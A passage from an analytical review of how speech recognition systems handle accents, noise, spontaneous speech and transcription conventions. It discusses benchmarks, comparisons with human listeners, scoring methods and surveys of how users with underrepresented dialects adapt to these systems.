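| England | 381 | 6.7% | 8.0% | 1.3 |
| Australian | 98 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0 |
| Canadian | 99 | 4.6% | 3.9% | −0.7 |

With added noise, the gap between the two largest groups, Indian and US speakers, grew from 2.0 to 3.9 points and the ratio from 1.3 to 1.5, so noise harmed recognition of the Indian speakers more on both measures. This is the clearest evidence so far that accent and noise can interact. But Ginjala and colleagues give figures for this system because its ratio grew most in noise, so the interaction is probably weaker in most other systems.

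Their measure, the highest group WER divided by the lowest, rose from 1.8 to almost 3. That overstates the change, because the Canadians had the lowest WER in noise, and their apparent improvement is surely due to chance. The ratio rises to 2.6 if the comparison group both times is the Australians, who had the lowest WER in the clean recordings.

The paper also reports that severe damage "compresses" the gaps between groups. When the researchers deleted 30% of each Fair-Speech recording, the ratio between the highest and lowest WERs among ethnic groups fell for every system. The ratio may have fallen only because the deletions raised every group's WER by a similar amount. Qwen's overall WER, for example, rose by 29 points. Adding 29 points to its WERs on the intact recordings for Black and white speakers (8.5% and 2.8%) would lower the ratio from 3.0 to 1.2 but leave the difference at 5.7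 points.

Inserted silence produced the largest ratio. Adding silence equal to a quarter of the clip's length quadrupled the errors that the smallest version of Whisper in the test made on African speakers, and the ratio rose from 3.2 to 15. The researchers suggest that a little silence sets off repetition loops for some accents. But the test had only 51 African clips, so a few loops would be enough to cause this increase, and the effect almost disappeared when they inserted more silence. Whisper v3 has the same weakness on clean audio. It transcribed one Indian speaker's sentence as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", and its WER for Indian speakers was 19%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 44%. These loops make Whisper a poor system for measuring an interaction.

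Noise already in the recordings doesn't seem to explain the gaps in Fair-Speech. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) estimated the noise in each clip and adjusted for it. The ethnic differences remained in all 34 comparisons, and the ratio between the worst and best groups grew by 15% on average. The adjustment could not account for echo or distortion.

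Ginjala and colleagues applied one alteration at a time, but a caller may have an unfamiliar accent, a noisy street and a bad line at once. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested combinations on voice agents handling retail requests and counted completed tasks instead of wrong words. The success rate of Google's agent fell by 4 points with noise, 1 with accents and 11 with realistic turn-taking, and by 15 with all three together, close to the sum. For xAI's agent, the separate losses added up to 16 points, but the combined loss was only 10. Effects measured separately therefore don't reliably predict the effect of combined conditions.

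### Speech Robust Bench

In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2025) assembled a much wider range of perturbations. The 114 perturbations include environmental noise at four levels, echo, filters, changes of speed and pitch, special effects and deliberate attacks on the system. They applied these to English and Spanish audiobooks and to TED talks. For conditions that are hard to simulate, they used real recordings of dinner parties and meetings, each made with close and distant microphones, and accented speech from Common Voice. They chose accented clips that had a label other than US English and a high score from a program that predicts listeners' ratings of sound quality.

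The basic score is the WER in a condition minus the WER on clean speech. Before averaging over conditions, the researchers divide this difference by an estimate of how much the condition reduces sound quality, so a 5-point rise counts for more in a mild condition than in a severe one. This is a sensible way to find fragile systems, but the result no longer measures how many extra words a system gets wrong, and it depends on the program that estimates quality.

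Whisper Large v2 was the most robust of the English systems on average. Nvidia's Canary, which then led the Open ASR Leaderboard, came fifth, partly because it handled echo and changes of speed and pitch less well. On accented English, Shah and colleagues report normalised scores (lower is better) of 11.2 for Whisper, 13.9 for Canary and 60.6 for a large wav2vec 2.0 system.

The accent scores compare recordings that differ in more than accent. Shah and colleagues subtract the WER on audiobooks from the WER on Common Voice, which has different speakers, sentences and microphones. They add no noise to the accented clips, so the benchmark can't show whether accent and noise interact. In Spanish, Canary's WER was 205 points higher on accented speech than on audiobooks. A gap that large requires a very large number of inserted words and must involve more than unfamiliar pronunciation. This one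 failure raised Canary's average score from about 24 to 120.

Whisper's WER rose more in Spanish than in English under almost every kind of alteration, while for some categories, the accuracy of Canary and Meta's MMS fell by similar amounts in both languages. Women had higher error rates than men on the English and Spanish audiobooks, but men had higher rates on TED talks, Common Voice and meetings. This comparison uses the ratio of the two groups' WERs in each condition, without subtracting the ratio on clean speech, so it mixes differences in robustness with differences that existed before any alteration. The reversals between datasets may also be due to which men and women happened to be in each one.

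### Simulated damage and naturally difficult speech

Two benchmarks from 2026 let us compare artificially damaged speech with speech that is hard to recognise even without alteration. For WildASR, *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same alterations to read sentences from FLEURS and to spontaneous conversations. The table gives averages over seven systems in English.

| Alteration | Read speech | Conversation |
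|---|---|---|
| None (WER) | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Echo | +5.3 | +12.0 |
| Distant microphone | +11.7 | +6.1 |
| Landline compression | +6.3 | +0.6 |
| Mobile compression | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| Clipping (flattened loud sounds) | +11.5 | +10.7 |
| Noise inserted in gaps | +2.5 | +67.7 |

Before any alteration, the WER was almost 16 points higher for the conversations than for the read sentences. No alteration raised the WER of the read sentences by that much. Speakers and vocabulary also differ between the two sources, so the gap can't be attributed to spontaneity alone. Still, a test that only adds noise to clean recordings of read speech could easily miss the larger difficulty of recognizing conversation.

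The effects also differ between read speech and conversation. Landline compression did more harm than mobile compression to recognition of read speech, but less to recognition of conversation. For the last row, the researchers inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each less than half a second long, and left the speech between them intact. This more than quadrupled the WER in conversation, probably because some systems filled the gaps with invented words.

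WildASR includes accented speakers as well, but tests them only on unaltered recordings. The seven systems had WERs of 2.2% to 6.8% on English with second-language accents, and the benchmark has no matching group of native speakers. On regional accents of Mandarin, one system, Qwen2-Audio, had a character error rate of 7.5% and the other six had 38% to 63%. (The character error rate is calculated like WER, with characters in place of words.)

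Simulating the speaker is riskier than simulating the room. Tay and colleagues used a speech synthesiser to imitate children saying the same sentences as the real children in their test. Whisper v3 had a WER of 3.7% on the imitations and 21.7% on the real children's speech. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the children's hesitations and unsteady articulation. Synthetic accents could mislead in the same way if they reproduce an accent's best-known sounds but not its variability.

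*Vividh-ASR*, by Juvekar, Manohar and colleagues (2026), sorts Hindi and Malayalam recordings into studio reading, news broadcasts, spontaneous speech, and studio reading with added noise. The results here are for the version of Whisper that did best in Hindi.

| Language | Studio | Studio with noise | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 12.4% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Malayalam | 27.3% | 50.8% | 50.3% |

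In Hindi, added noise is a poor substitute for spontaneous speech. In Malayalam, the two look equally hard, though similar error rates could come from different kinds of errors. The noisy set also differs from the studio set in more than noise. In Hindi, it has 3 hours of audio, compared with 12.5 in the studio set, and three of the six systems tested had a lower WER on the noisy set. Noise is unlikely to have helped them, so the noisy set probably contains easier sentences or clearer speakers. Comparing each clip with an altered version of itself would avoid this problem.

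### Accent information inside a system

*ACES* (Parekh, 2026) altered the numbers inside a system, rather than its input as in noise experiments. The system, wav2vec 2.0 base, processes sound in twelve layers, and each layer describes every short stretch of audio with 768 numbers. Parekh averaged these numbers over each clip and looked for combinations that differ between accents. Eight combinations in the third layer were enough for a simple classifier to identify the accent in 96% of cases. Together they form what the paper calls an accent subspace.

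To test whether these combinations matter for recognition, Parekh made changes to the audio that were far too quiet to hear. The changes were chosen both to cause errors and to shift the numbers within the accent subspace. Parekh compared this attack with three controls: one designed only to cause errors, one aimed at random combinations of the same size, and one aimed at combinations learned from shuffled accent labels.

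| Condition | Gap between the best and worst accents (points) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 21.3 |
| Errors only | 29.7 |
| Random combinations | 30.9 |
| Accent combinations | 31.8 |

The paper's abstract emphasises that the gap grew by nearly 50%, but most of that growth also occurred with random combinations. Only the last 0.9 points are specific to accent. That difference is small, but six of the seven accents had a higher WER than with random combinations, and the difference disappeared when the labels were shuffled. With changes five times as strong, the difference between accent and random combinations was 4.8 points.

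When Parekh then reduced the accent combinations to half strength, the average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0% and the gap from 21.3 to 21.7 points, although the change might have been expected to make the system treat accents more alike. Welsh speakers lost 0.7 points and US speakers gained 0.1. The proposed explanation is that the same numbers help to distinguish both accents and speech sounds, which is plausible because vowels distinguish both accents and words.

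However, the evidence for a wider gap is weak. Each accent has 100 clips of perhaps ten words, so Welsh speakers' loss is about seven words. Parekh dismisses a 0.5-point narrowing of the gap under attack as noise, and a 0.4-point widening deserves the same caution. The experiment does show that weakening the accent information didn't help. The system dates from 2020 and was trained on audiobooks, and even its US speakers had a WER of 19%, so newer systems may respond differently. Parekh also didn't control for recording conditions. If most of the Bermudian clips came from a few people with similar microphones, the "accent" combinations could partly encode their equipment, and shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this.

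Other changes inside a system can narrow the gap. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that a repair to Microsoft's WavLM reduced the gap between the best- and worst-recognized accents in Sanabria and colleagues' conversations from 12.6 to 8.6 points. Recognition improved for every accent group.

### More speakers or more hours

Changing the training data tests more directly what a system needs to recognize speech in a new accent. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) trained many versions of one system, varying the number of speakers, the minutes of speech from each and the number of accents. They then tested each version on accents absent from its training data. They trained the English versions on Americans reading audiobooks and tested them on people speaking English as a second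 language. They trained the Spanish and Mandarin versions mainly on speakers in Mexico and Anhui province, respectively, and tested them on other regional accents.

With the total amount of training audio fixed, more speakers meant fewer errors. The figures are character error rates.

| Language | Total audio | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
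| Spanish | 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin | 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

Most of the improvement in English came from the first few extra speakers. The researchers also trained English versions on up to 40 hours of speech from a single American. More hours improved recognition of other Americans, but the error rate on second-language speakers stayed at about 20%. Training on 20 minutes of speech from each of fifteen speakers gave a lower error rate on second-language speakers.

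Adding accents made little difference, which surprised the researchers. But they replaced at most four of the 15 or 20 training speakers, one for each new accent, and the speakers added in English had Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand accents. The experiment shows that a few native speakers with other accents do little to improve recognition of Korean or Arabic speakers, but it didn't test a training set in which half the speakers had learned English as a second language. The English test also had only one speaker for each of its six accents, and the paper's margins of error cover variation between repeated training runs, not the choice of those six speakers.

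Training on many accents may also help less if the training recordings contain a different kind of speech from the test. When Jin and colleagues trained Whisper further on a large collection of read English in many accents, its WER on their research discussions rose for all four model sizes, in one case from 13.5% to 15.8%. Training that model on the discussions themselves lowered its WER to 4.5%, but the same three people spoke in the training and test recordings, so it may have learned their voices and vocabulary.

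Hours of audio are therefore as poor a measure of coverage in training data as in tests. Descriptions of a collection should give the number of speakers for each accent first, then the minutes per speaker.

### People speak differently in noise

When researchers add noise to a recording, they can attribute a rise in errors to that noise, which they can rarely do with naturally noisy clips such as Vimarsha's. But adding traffic noise to speech recorded in a quiet room does not reproduce the Lombard effect, in which people in noisy places involuntarily speak louder and higher, lengthen their vowels and shift the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another.

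*Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019) measured how accuracy is affected by the Lombard effect, the way people change their speech when they hear noise. The researchers used recordings of 54 people reading short commands. Half the recordings were made in quiet and half while the speakers heard loud noise through headphones, which kept the noise out of the recording. The researchers then mixed the same background chatter into both halves. When the noise was less than about twice as powerful as the voice, a system trained on ordinary speech did worse on the Lombard speech, so the usual simulation, which adds noise to speech recorded in quiet, overstated the system's accuracy. In louder noise, the simulation understated it.

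The noise tests by Ginjala and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues fall in the range where simulation made the system look more accurate than it was. This may not apply to current systems, because Ma and colleagues trained a small model on six-word commands. In *Noise-Aware Lombard Speech Synthesis via Flow-GRPO for Intelligibility Optimization*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a synthesiser to make similar changes to its speech and found that the speech became easier to understand in noise. But they rewarded the synthesiser for speech that a recognition system transcribed correctly, whereas people adjust their voices for human listeners.

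The Lombard effect could also alter an accent gap, because it changes vowel length and resonance, which help distinguish accents. Neither study compares accents. A test could do so by playing noise through headphones while people speak, as *Deep Speech* (2014) did to collect training data for an early neural system. Speakers of each accent would record the same sentences with and without the headphone noise, and the researchers would then add identical noise to both recordings. Comparing the quiet recording before and after adding noise would show how much harm the noise does by itself. Comparing the two noisy versions would show how much the change of voice helps or hurts recognition for each accent.

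## Evidence from human listeners, transcribers and users

The noise experiments measured how much an alteration harmed recognition, but not whether a person would have understood the speech. A WER of 25% on one accent may be caused by weaknesses in the system, or the recordings may be hard for everybody. Researchers can check by asking people to transcribe the same clips. People also write the reference transcripts, and many change how they talk when a device misunderstands them, so their mistakes and habits also affect published error rates.

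### Speech that people also find hard

*Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) found that a speech recognition system and human transcribers tended to have trouble with the same speakers. In one of its two sets of American phone calls, the correlation between machine and human error rates across speakers was 0.80 after the researchers removed outliers. Each speaker took part in only one call, so the study can't separate the effects of the voice, the topic and the phone line.

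The same study shows how human error rates can serve as a control. The system had a WER of 5.9% on test speakers who also appeared in its training data and 7.5% on the others. Human transcribers had WERs of 6.0% and 7.7% on the same two groups, so the system's gap arose because the speakers missing from the training data were harder to understand, not because it had been trained on the other speakers' voices.

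Researchers can apply the same subtraction to accents:

excess gap = (system's WER on B − system's WER on A) − (listeners' WER on B − listeners' WER on A)

Suppose listeners have WERs of 10% on accent A and 14% on accent B, while a system has 8% and 16%. The system's accent gap is 8 points and the listeners' is 4, so half of the system's gap remains after allowing for how hard the recordings are for people. A developer could still claim that the system matches people, because with equal amounts of speech in each accent, both average 12%.

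### Listening tests in Dutch

*Benchmarking human performance for continuous speech recognition* (Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues, 1996) called it well established that people outperformed computers "by orders of magnitude". But AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that current systems do remarkably well in noise and sometimes surpass people.

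*Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared speech recognition systems with native Dutch listeners on the speech of children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The systems did about as well as the listeners overall, and better in some cases. The most accurate system was Google Telephony, which Google designed for phone speech. Slight differences between people and systems depended on the speaker's age, regional accent and length of utterance, and the researchers recommend further work on ageing voices and regional accents. They also found that the choice of test clips affected the conclusion, because the systems' results on the clips that people heard differed from their results on the full test sets.

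*Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech* (Huisman, 2026) reports an experiment in which twenty native Dutch speakers transcribed 40 sentences that children aged 7 to 11 had said to a machine. Half of the listeners were parents or carers.

| Transcriber | WER |
|---|---|
| Parents and carers | 18.0% |
| Other listeners | 17.2% |
| Google Telephony | 12.8% |
| Conformer (a research system) | 18.5% |

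None of the differences Huisman tested was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that people and systems perform equally well. Averaged over sentences, the listeners' WER was 3.2 points higher than Google's, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points. Google's system could therefore be almost 9 points better than the listeners or more than 2 points worse.

One nine-year-old spoke the two sentences with the highest listener error rates, 81% and 56%. Without them, the listeners' average over sentences would fall from 17.0% to 14.3%, though Google's might fall too. The speakers' ages covered a narrow range and made no clear difference.

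The listeners heard each clip only once, because people in conversation can't replay what someone has said. In a trial before the main experiment, one person had a WER of 20.4% after hearing the clips once and 13.7% after going through them again with up to three plays each. This result comes from only one person, who had already heard the clips, but the improvement is larger than the difference between the listeners and Google's system. A single hearing is a fair test of how well people understand conversation, but it underestimates the accuracy of professional transcribers, who can rewind.

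WER also favors guessing over leaving a blank, because a wrong guess counts no more than a missing word and some guesses are right. Listeners left out many more words than the systems did, probably because people tend to write nothing when they are unsure. But for someone reading the transcript, a blank can be safer than a plausible wrong word.

Popa's *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech* compared listeners with speech recognition systems on ten sentences from each of four regions, spoken by teenagers and people over 65. Listeners could play each clip twice. The systems had lower WERs than the listeners, and error rates varied by region. But the listeners were Dutch, and people who grew up in Flanders might have done better.

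### What human parity does and doesn't excuse

The human error rate depends heavily on who is listening. Parents and carers did no better than others on the children's speech, perhaps because they are used to their own children rather than other people's. In *Human vs AI*, a similar experiment with Dutch teenagers, listeners aged 20 to 24 who regularly spent time with teenagers did significantly better than those who didn't. The system outperformed the average listener in both groups.

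The effect of familiarity can be much larger. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) tested recognition of a Czech speaker with severely impaired speech. Eight strangers had an average character error rate of 118%, while four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%. The best listener had an error rate of 42% and was significantly more accurate than a system adapted to the speaker's voice. However, that listener had helped to prepare the study's recordings. If the system had been compared only with strangers, it would have appeared to surpass human ability.

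*A study on native American English speech recognition by Indian listeners* (2021) found that error rates varied with the listeners' own linguistic background, perhaps because some groups had heard more American English. A test that compares a system with human listeners across accents therefore needs listeners who know each accent. If every listener is American, their difficulty with Nigerian English will make a system's errors on it look normal.

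When listeners who know an accent make as many errors as a system does, the recording itself is probably unclear, and better training on that accent may not help much. Missing a word because a door slammed is understandable, but that doesn't make the transcript good enough to use. A WER of 17% is about one error for every six words, and software that transcribes a finished recording can't ask a patient to repeat an answer, as a doctor could.

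Human parity on one kind of speech does not extend to others. Beaver argues that claims of human parity don't match real-world use, especially by non-native speakers. For example, CARB's tutors accepted many accented answers that the speech recognition systems got wrong.

### How reference transcripts can distort an accent gap

Reference transcripts vary with the person who writes them. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) compared three people's transcripts of the same interviews and found differences of 7.8% to 9.5%, calculated in the same way as WER. Ignoring capital letters, which German uses for all nouns, reduced these figures by less than one percentage point. The output of a system with a WER of 8% on such interviews may differ from the reference no more than another person's transcript would.

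Mistakes in the reference transcript distort an accent gap when they are more common for one accent. Suppose a system transcribes everyone perfectly, but a transcriber who doesn't know accent B mishears 2% of words in accent A and 6% in accent B. The system's measured WERs will be 2% and 6%, a gap of 4 points that comes entirely from the transcriber. The gap can also look too small if the transcriber and the system both replace an unfamiliar pronunciation with the same common word, because the system's error is then scored as correct.

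Transcribers can also "correct" a dialect's grammar. In African American English, "she be working" means she works regularly. If the reference transcript has "she is working", which changes the meaning, a system is scored as correct only if it makes the same change. Training a system on such transcripts would teach it to do so.

Using the script as the reference is risky too, because people sometimes misread it. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) reports that 53.5% of the sentences Dutch children read aloud in one collection differed from the prompt. A system scored against the prompts would be penalized for correctly transcribing what the children said. Adults reading in a second language may stumble more often than native speakers, which would exaggerate the gap in accuracy between the two groups. CARB's researchers avoided this problem by having people re-record misread answers.

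Rules about fillers such as "um" can have the same effect. According to *Beyond WER* (2026), second-language learners use fillers more than twice as often as native speakers. Suppose fillers make up 4% of native speakers' words and 9% of learners' words, and a system omits all of them but gets everything else right. The WERs are 4% and 9% if the reference transcript includes fillers, but both are zero if the scoring program removes them first.

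A listener can understand every word and still be marked wrong for spelling. One of the hardest sentences for Huisman's listeners was "me vader me broer en me moeder" ("my father, my brother and my mother"), in which the child used "me", a reduced form of "mijn". A listener who wrote "mijn" all three times but got everything else right would have three errors in seven words, or a WER of 43%. The listeners' average WER on this sentence was 36%. Huisman had told them to write the form they heard, but the difference is slight in fast speech. Popa found that both people and systems had trouble with such pairs.

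### Scoring against several accepted transcripts

A fairer method is to list every acceptable way of writing each word. Bhogale and colleagues did this for Vimarsha, their test of 22 Indian languages. In these languages, loanwords often have no standard spelling, and people divide compound words differently. They call the result a lattice, which is a sequence of positions that each have one or more accepted forms.

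Here is how it would work for a Scottish speaker who says "I cannae mind her name", where "mind" means "remember".

1. Several recognition systems transcribe the clip. Suppose they write "I cannae mind her name", "I can't mind her name" and "I cannot find her name".
2. A program lines up the transcripts on the words they share ("I", "her", "name") and groups the differences. The second position gets "cannae", "can't" and "cannot", and the third gets "mind" and "find".
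3. An annotator checks each group, adds missing forms and removes wrong ones. "Find" goes, because the speaker said "mind". A second annotator checks the result.
4. To score a new transcript, the program chooses the path through the lattice that gives the fewest errors.

| Transcript to score | WER against "I cannae mind her name" | WER against the lattice |
|---|---|---|
| I can't mind her name | 20% | 0% |
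| I can't find her name | 40% | 20% |

The lattice does not penalise the spelling of "cannae" but still counts "find" as an error. Annotators can accept a form in one sentence and reject it in another, whereas ordinary normalisation applies the same rules to every recording.

Vimarsha has an average of 1.5 accepted forms per word, and 133 annotators checked these forms. An earlier method, which used language models to suggest the variants, had lowered measured error rates by 6.3 points across the 22 languages. Bhogale and colleagues used suggestions from recognition systems instead, because language models can invent spellings that nobody uses.

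This approach can favour the systems that supply the suggestions, because annotators see those systems' preferred spellings, while another system's equally valid spelling may be missing. An annotator who doesn't know the dialect could also leave "find" in the lattice, and every system that made that error would then be marked correct. A comparison between accents needs annotators who are equally familiar with each accent and equally generous in accepting alternatives. Otherwise the lattice could create a gap between accents or hide a real one.

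### Scoring sounds instead of words

Some systems transcribe speech as sounds instead of words, using the International Phonetic Alphabet. Researchers usually score them by phoneme error rate (PER), which has the same formula as WER but counts phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words in a language. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Saha, Bao and Patwari, 2026) tested whether accent gaps disappear when the scoring tolerates small differences in pronunciation.

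Their measure, Soft PER, ignores two kinds of substitution. First, it sorts 254 sounds into 62 groups and treats sounds in the same group as identical, such as an ordinary "p" and one with a strong puff of air. Second, it accepts 90 further pairs, but only in languages where the two sounds can overlap. For example, the quick tap in the middle of an American "water" counts as a kind of "t" in English and a kind of "r" in Spanish, but "t" and "r" are still not interchangeable.

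Saha and colleagues tested two systems, ZIPA and WhisperIPA, on several collections, including one of voice commands recorded in the United States. The table shows how much higher the PER in that collection was for non-native speakers from Latin America than the average for all speakers.

| System | Standard PER | Soft PER |
|---|---|---|
| ZIPA | 5.7 points | 3.7 points |
| WhisperIPA | 6.3 points | 3.4 points |

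The tolerated substitutions account for about a third of ZIPA's gap and almost half of WhisperIPA's. Non-native speakers from Asia had higher error rates than nearly every group of native speakers. In the Edinburgh conversations, ZIPA's difference between Black and white speakers fell only from 7.4 to 5.4 points, though the smallest ethnic group had only six people.

The remaining gaps don't prove that the systems misheard anyone, because nobody transcribed the sounds by ear. Software generated the references from written transcripts, using standard pronunciations. If a speaker pronounces "ship" with the vowel of "sheep" and the system records that vowel correctly, standard PER counts an error, and so does Soft PER unless its lists accept the substitution. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the error rates of accented speakers.

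Soft PER can also miss real errors. One of its accepted pairs for English is "d" and "t", so a system that transcribes "bad" as "bat" gets no penalty, even though the word has changed.

References made by ear would help, but people also find accented sounds hard to label. *PEDBench* (2026), a test of whether systems can detect mispronounced sounds, found some speech in L2-Arctic ambiguous and hard to transcribe consistently. Phoneme scores are useful for identifying which sounds cause trouble, but a carefully checked word transcript is probably still more reliable for measuring an accent gap.

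### How people adapt, and what it costs them

Error rates don't show what people do after a system misunderstands them. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed and interviewed speakers of underrepresented dialects at four sites in the United States between 2023 and 2025. They analysed responses from 215 people: 86 in Atlanta, mostly Black; 61 on the Gulf Coast, including speakers of French Creole; 43 in Miami Beach, many of them Hispanic or Caribbean; and 25 in Tucson, mostly Native American.

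| Response when a system fails | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Repeat what they said | 83% |
| Speak louder* | 73% |
| Slow down* | 71% |
| Do the task by hand* | 69% |
| Enunciate more* | 67% |
| Change the words* | 60% |
| Stop using the technology | 50% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 27% |
| Ask someone else to do it | 22% |

The rows with an asterisk leave out Atlanta, where an earlier questionnaire had only one option for changing one's speech, which 58% chose. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on "my white voice" to talk to Siri, Apple's assistant. Such efforts may not work, since the study of British varieties found that speaking more slowly did not help.

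Recognition errors can hurt users emotionally as well as waste their time. Over half of the participants reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion, and 27% felt self-conscious about their speech. One person in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Several knew that the technology hadn't been designed for people like them and still blamed themselves when it failed. Even so, 76% said they would give voice samples to improve it, and 63% said they would pay for a service that understood them better.

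Liang and Wassink describe the 50% as having completely stopped using speech recognition. That seems too strong, because all the participants reported regular use of voice technology. Many probably gave up on one product or task. The study has no comparison group, and people with standard accents repeat themselves to voice assistants too, so the survey can't show how much of this effort is due to dialect. The researchers recruited volunteers through advertisements, community centres and universities, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part.

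Accent can also put people at a disadvantage even when a system gets every word right. University of Washington researchers reported in November 2026 that models gave the same scripts lower scores when they were spoken in some accents. Perfect transcripts of those recordings would all have a WER of zero, so WER could not measure this difference.

### Why usage logs understate failure

A company might try to measure accent gaps from its own records of how customers use a product. These records contain plenty of real speech, but only from people who kept using the product, speaking in whatever way they found worked.

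Suppose speakers of some accent fall into two groups of equal size. When they speak in their normal voices, 40% of the first group's requests fail and 20% of the second group's, or 30% overall. The first group gives up on the product, while the second reduces its failure rate to 10% by speaking slowly and avoiding certain words. The failure rate in the company's logs will then be 10%, a third of the true figure, and it would look even better if the product drove away more of its worst-served users.

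Repeated attempts make failure rates from usage logs harder to interpret. If someone needs three attempts to set a timer, the logs contain two failures, which raises the failure rate per attempt. But a company that counts completed tasks would record a success. When people type a message instead of dictating it, the logs have no record of what they would have said.

Logs are also a poor guide to how a system would handle conversation between people, since people talk differently to machines. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020) cites a study in which a program could classify from the sound whether someone was talking to a person or a chatbot, with 81% accuracy. If developers train a new version on their logs, it will learn the way people talk to machines better than the way they talk naturally.

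A company could estimate what its logs miss by recruiting people with each accent, including some who have stopped using the product. Each person would talk to a friend, then make a set of requests in their usual voice, then repeat them in the voice they use for machines. Comparing the two sets would show how much of the product's apparent accuracy depends on users changing how they speak.
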